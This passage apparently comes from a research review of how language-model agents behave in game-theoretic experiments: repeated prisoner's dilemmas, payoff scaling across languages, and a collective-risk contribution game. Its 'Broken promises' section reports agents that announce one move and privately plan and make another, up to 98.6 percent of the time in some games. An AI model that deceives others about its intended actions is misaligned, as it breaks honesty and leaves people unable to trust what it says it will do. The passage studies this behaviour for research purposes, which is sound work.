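Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9, so its sudden drop after that looks like a response to knowing when the game would end. Affonso compares Gemini to the profit-seeking player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who imitates tit-for-tat until defecting becomes worthwhile.

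Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round 1 and 57 percent of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not apply backward induction. A plain tit-for-tat player would show a similar decline even though it treats the last round like any other, because some of the fixed opponents defect.

In CoopEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in a single-round game, which offers the same incentives as the last round of a repeated game. CoopEval and Affonso tested different models, but the difference in prompts may matter more. CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, while Affonso's prompts gave only the rules, the history and a question.

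Results for Llama 3.3 70B conflict more sharply. In Affonso's experiment, it cooperated 14 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 percent after a defection. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same model cooperated consistently in several games. It played against copies of itself, in games expected to continue, with instructions to aim for long-term rewards. A cooperation rate for this model is therefore meaningful only when reported with the prompt and the opponents.

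Repetition can also leave a model less cooperative than it would be in a single round. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave GPT-4o agents cooperative or selfish personalities. Pairs with at least one selfish agent generally cooperated less in the last round of a repeated game than in a single-round game, although no further rounds followed in either case.

### Broken promises

Messages before play made people much more cooperative in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do what they announce. Five agents played ten rounds of each of six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made its actual move. Afterwards, it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and these ratings became part of its next prompt.

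In groups of five copies, how often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |

Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans already included the breach in more than 90 percent of cases. Shi and colleagues call these breaches premeditated, but the plan is also text the model generated, and it may not show what caused the later move.

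Agents can break their announcements without hurting anyone, so a count of lies alone does not separate harmful ones from harmless ones. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. All of them prefer five cheap meals to five expensive ones, but each gains by ordering the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, so each ended up with the equilibrium payoff of 2. Llama agents usually announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and they earned 2.99 each, almost the 3 that full cooperation would bring.

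Agents sometimes became more honest in their announcements with experience. In the diners' game, all Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second and 12 to 28 percent in later rounds. GPT-5.2 and Claude also became much more honest in the public goods game. But GPT-5.2 became less honest in a game where one player must volunteer to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, breaking its word 10 percent of the time at first and more than 30 percent by the fifth round.

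When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in a group, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so the trust ratings did not protect the agents with lower payoffs.

### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect how anyone plays, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant effect among people. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran the same test on five language models. Copies of the same model played each other in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompts described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Each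 agent's prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

The second and third columns show the lowest and highest cooperation rates among the ten scales. The last two show how much higher the cooperation rate was, in percentage points, when the prompt called agents cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", all penalties at most 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
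|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

These differences are probably not due to chance, but the models responded in different directions. Grok mostly defected when penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative with larger penalties. An average over the five models would hide much of this variation.

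Oddly, agents often cooperated less when the prompt called them cooperative. This may be partly because a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation helps the police, which in this game means defecting. That would not explain why, for Claude and Gemini, the effect changes direction with the size of the penalties, and Han and colleagues do not claim to know the reason.

For each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The effect was largest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties and then told the agents to maximise a reward, so differences between languages may come from the wording.

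The payoffs are easy to misread in other ways too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same table of numbers as rewards. If they were rewards, the option the paper counts as defection would be the cooperative one.

### Paying to prevent a loss

The clearest test of whether models respond to incentives comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which uses a version of Milinski and colleagues' collective-risk game with the same basic rules. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 in total, they lose what they have left with probability p.

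The group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and by just reaching the target when p is above one half, for instance with each player paying a fair share of 20. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target most often when the risk was high.

Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, first in groups of six copies of the same model. Except for Grok, which contributed much more, the models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Extreme caution might explain this even at a low risk, but four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, when contributing costs money and helps nobody.

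The original prompt called the pool a climate account and said that the group "must" reach the target. Making this wording more neutral had little effect. Removing two hints about equal shares also had little effect, except that Qwen and Grok contributed more. Adding a statement that only the agent's own final payoff counted had the largest effect. The table shows average contributions per agent.

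| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high. It is one of the newest models in any of these experiments, but one model in one game is weak evidence that newer models respond better to incentives. The experiments by Tewolde, Affonso, Han, Shi and their colleagues all used earlier GPT models.

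The models sometimes failed to adapt even when they could identify which choice would earn more. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly whether paying a fair share or paying nothing would earn more at a given risk. But when they played under the original prompt, they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. GPT-4 had shown a similar gap between prediction and action in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

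Huynh and colleagues also placed a single model among five agents that followed fixed rules. If the others always contribute 4 or always contribute 0, the model can't affect the outcome, so it should contribute nothing. No model ever did this. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with fixed partners, and in all 186 the best play happened to be the fair share. Some early contributions make sense because the model did not know that its partners were following fixed rules. But Qwen and Grok kept contributing 8 to 16 units per game after the outcome was settled. Arithmetic errors may explain part of this, since the prompt did not show the running total.

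The models responded to their partners. For all of them except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while the risk explained at most 5 percent, even including its combined effect with partner type. If they had played perfectly, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

Language models therefore seem to respond more to the kind of situation a prompt describes than to the numbers in it. Many change their behaviour in the last round, when a mediator is available or when a partner defects. Raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 or the risk from 10 to 90 percent usually makes little difference, but changing the units, which shouldn't matter, can make a large one. We would expect this if the models mostly reproduce familiar patterns, such as tit-for-tat and equal shares, and details of the prompt determine which pattern they follow. This is still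 an interpretation, because the experiments record the models' choices but not what caused them.

### Mixed groups

A strategy that works when all the agents use the same model can fail in a mixed group. Gemini agents almost always paid exactly 2 per round, so groups of six reached the target every time with nothing to spare. Qwen agents usually paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents paid a little or a lot more than necessary, so they could make up for a Qwen agent's missing last payment.

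Selection does not necessarily correct this, because within any one group, whoever contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of just six agents, in which agents copied models that earned more. Selection favoured Qwen, and at a 90 percent risk it lowered the expected success rate to 47 percent, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random.

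In CoopEval, by contrast, selection raised cooperation under repetition almost to its maximum, and models that cooperated with each other could outperform other pairs in a large population. Selection also favoured cooperation in the collective-risk game when the population grew to 30 agents who met in random groups. At risks of 50 and 90 percent, it favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came with as few as seven or eight agents.
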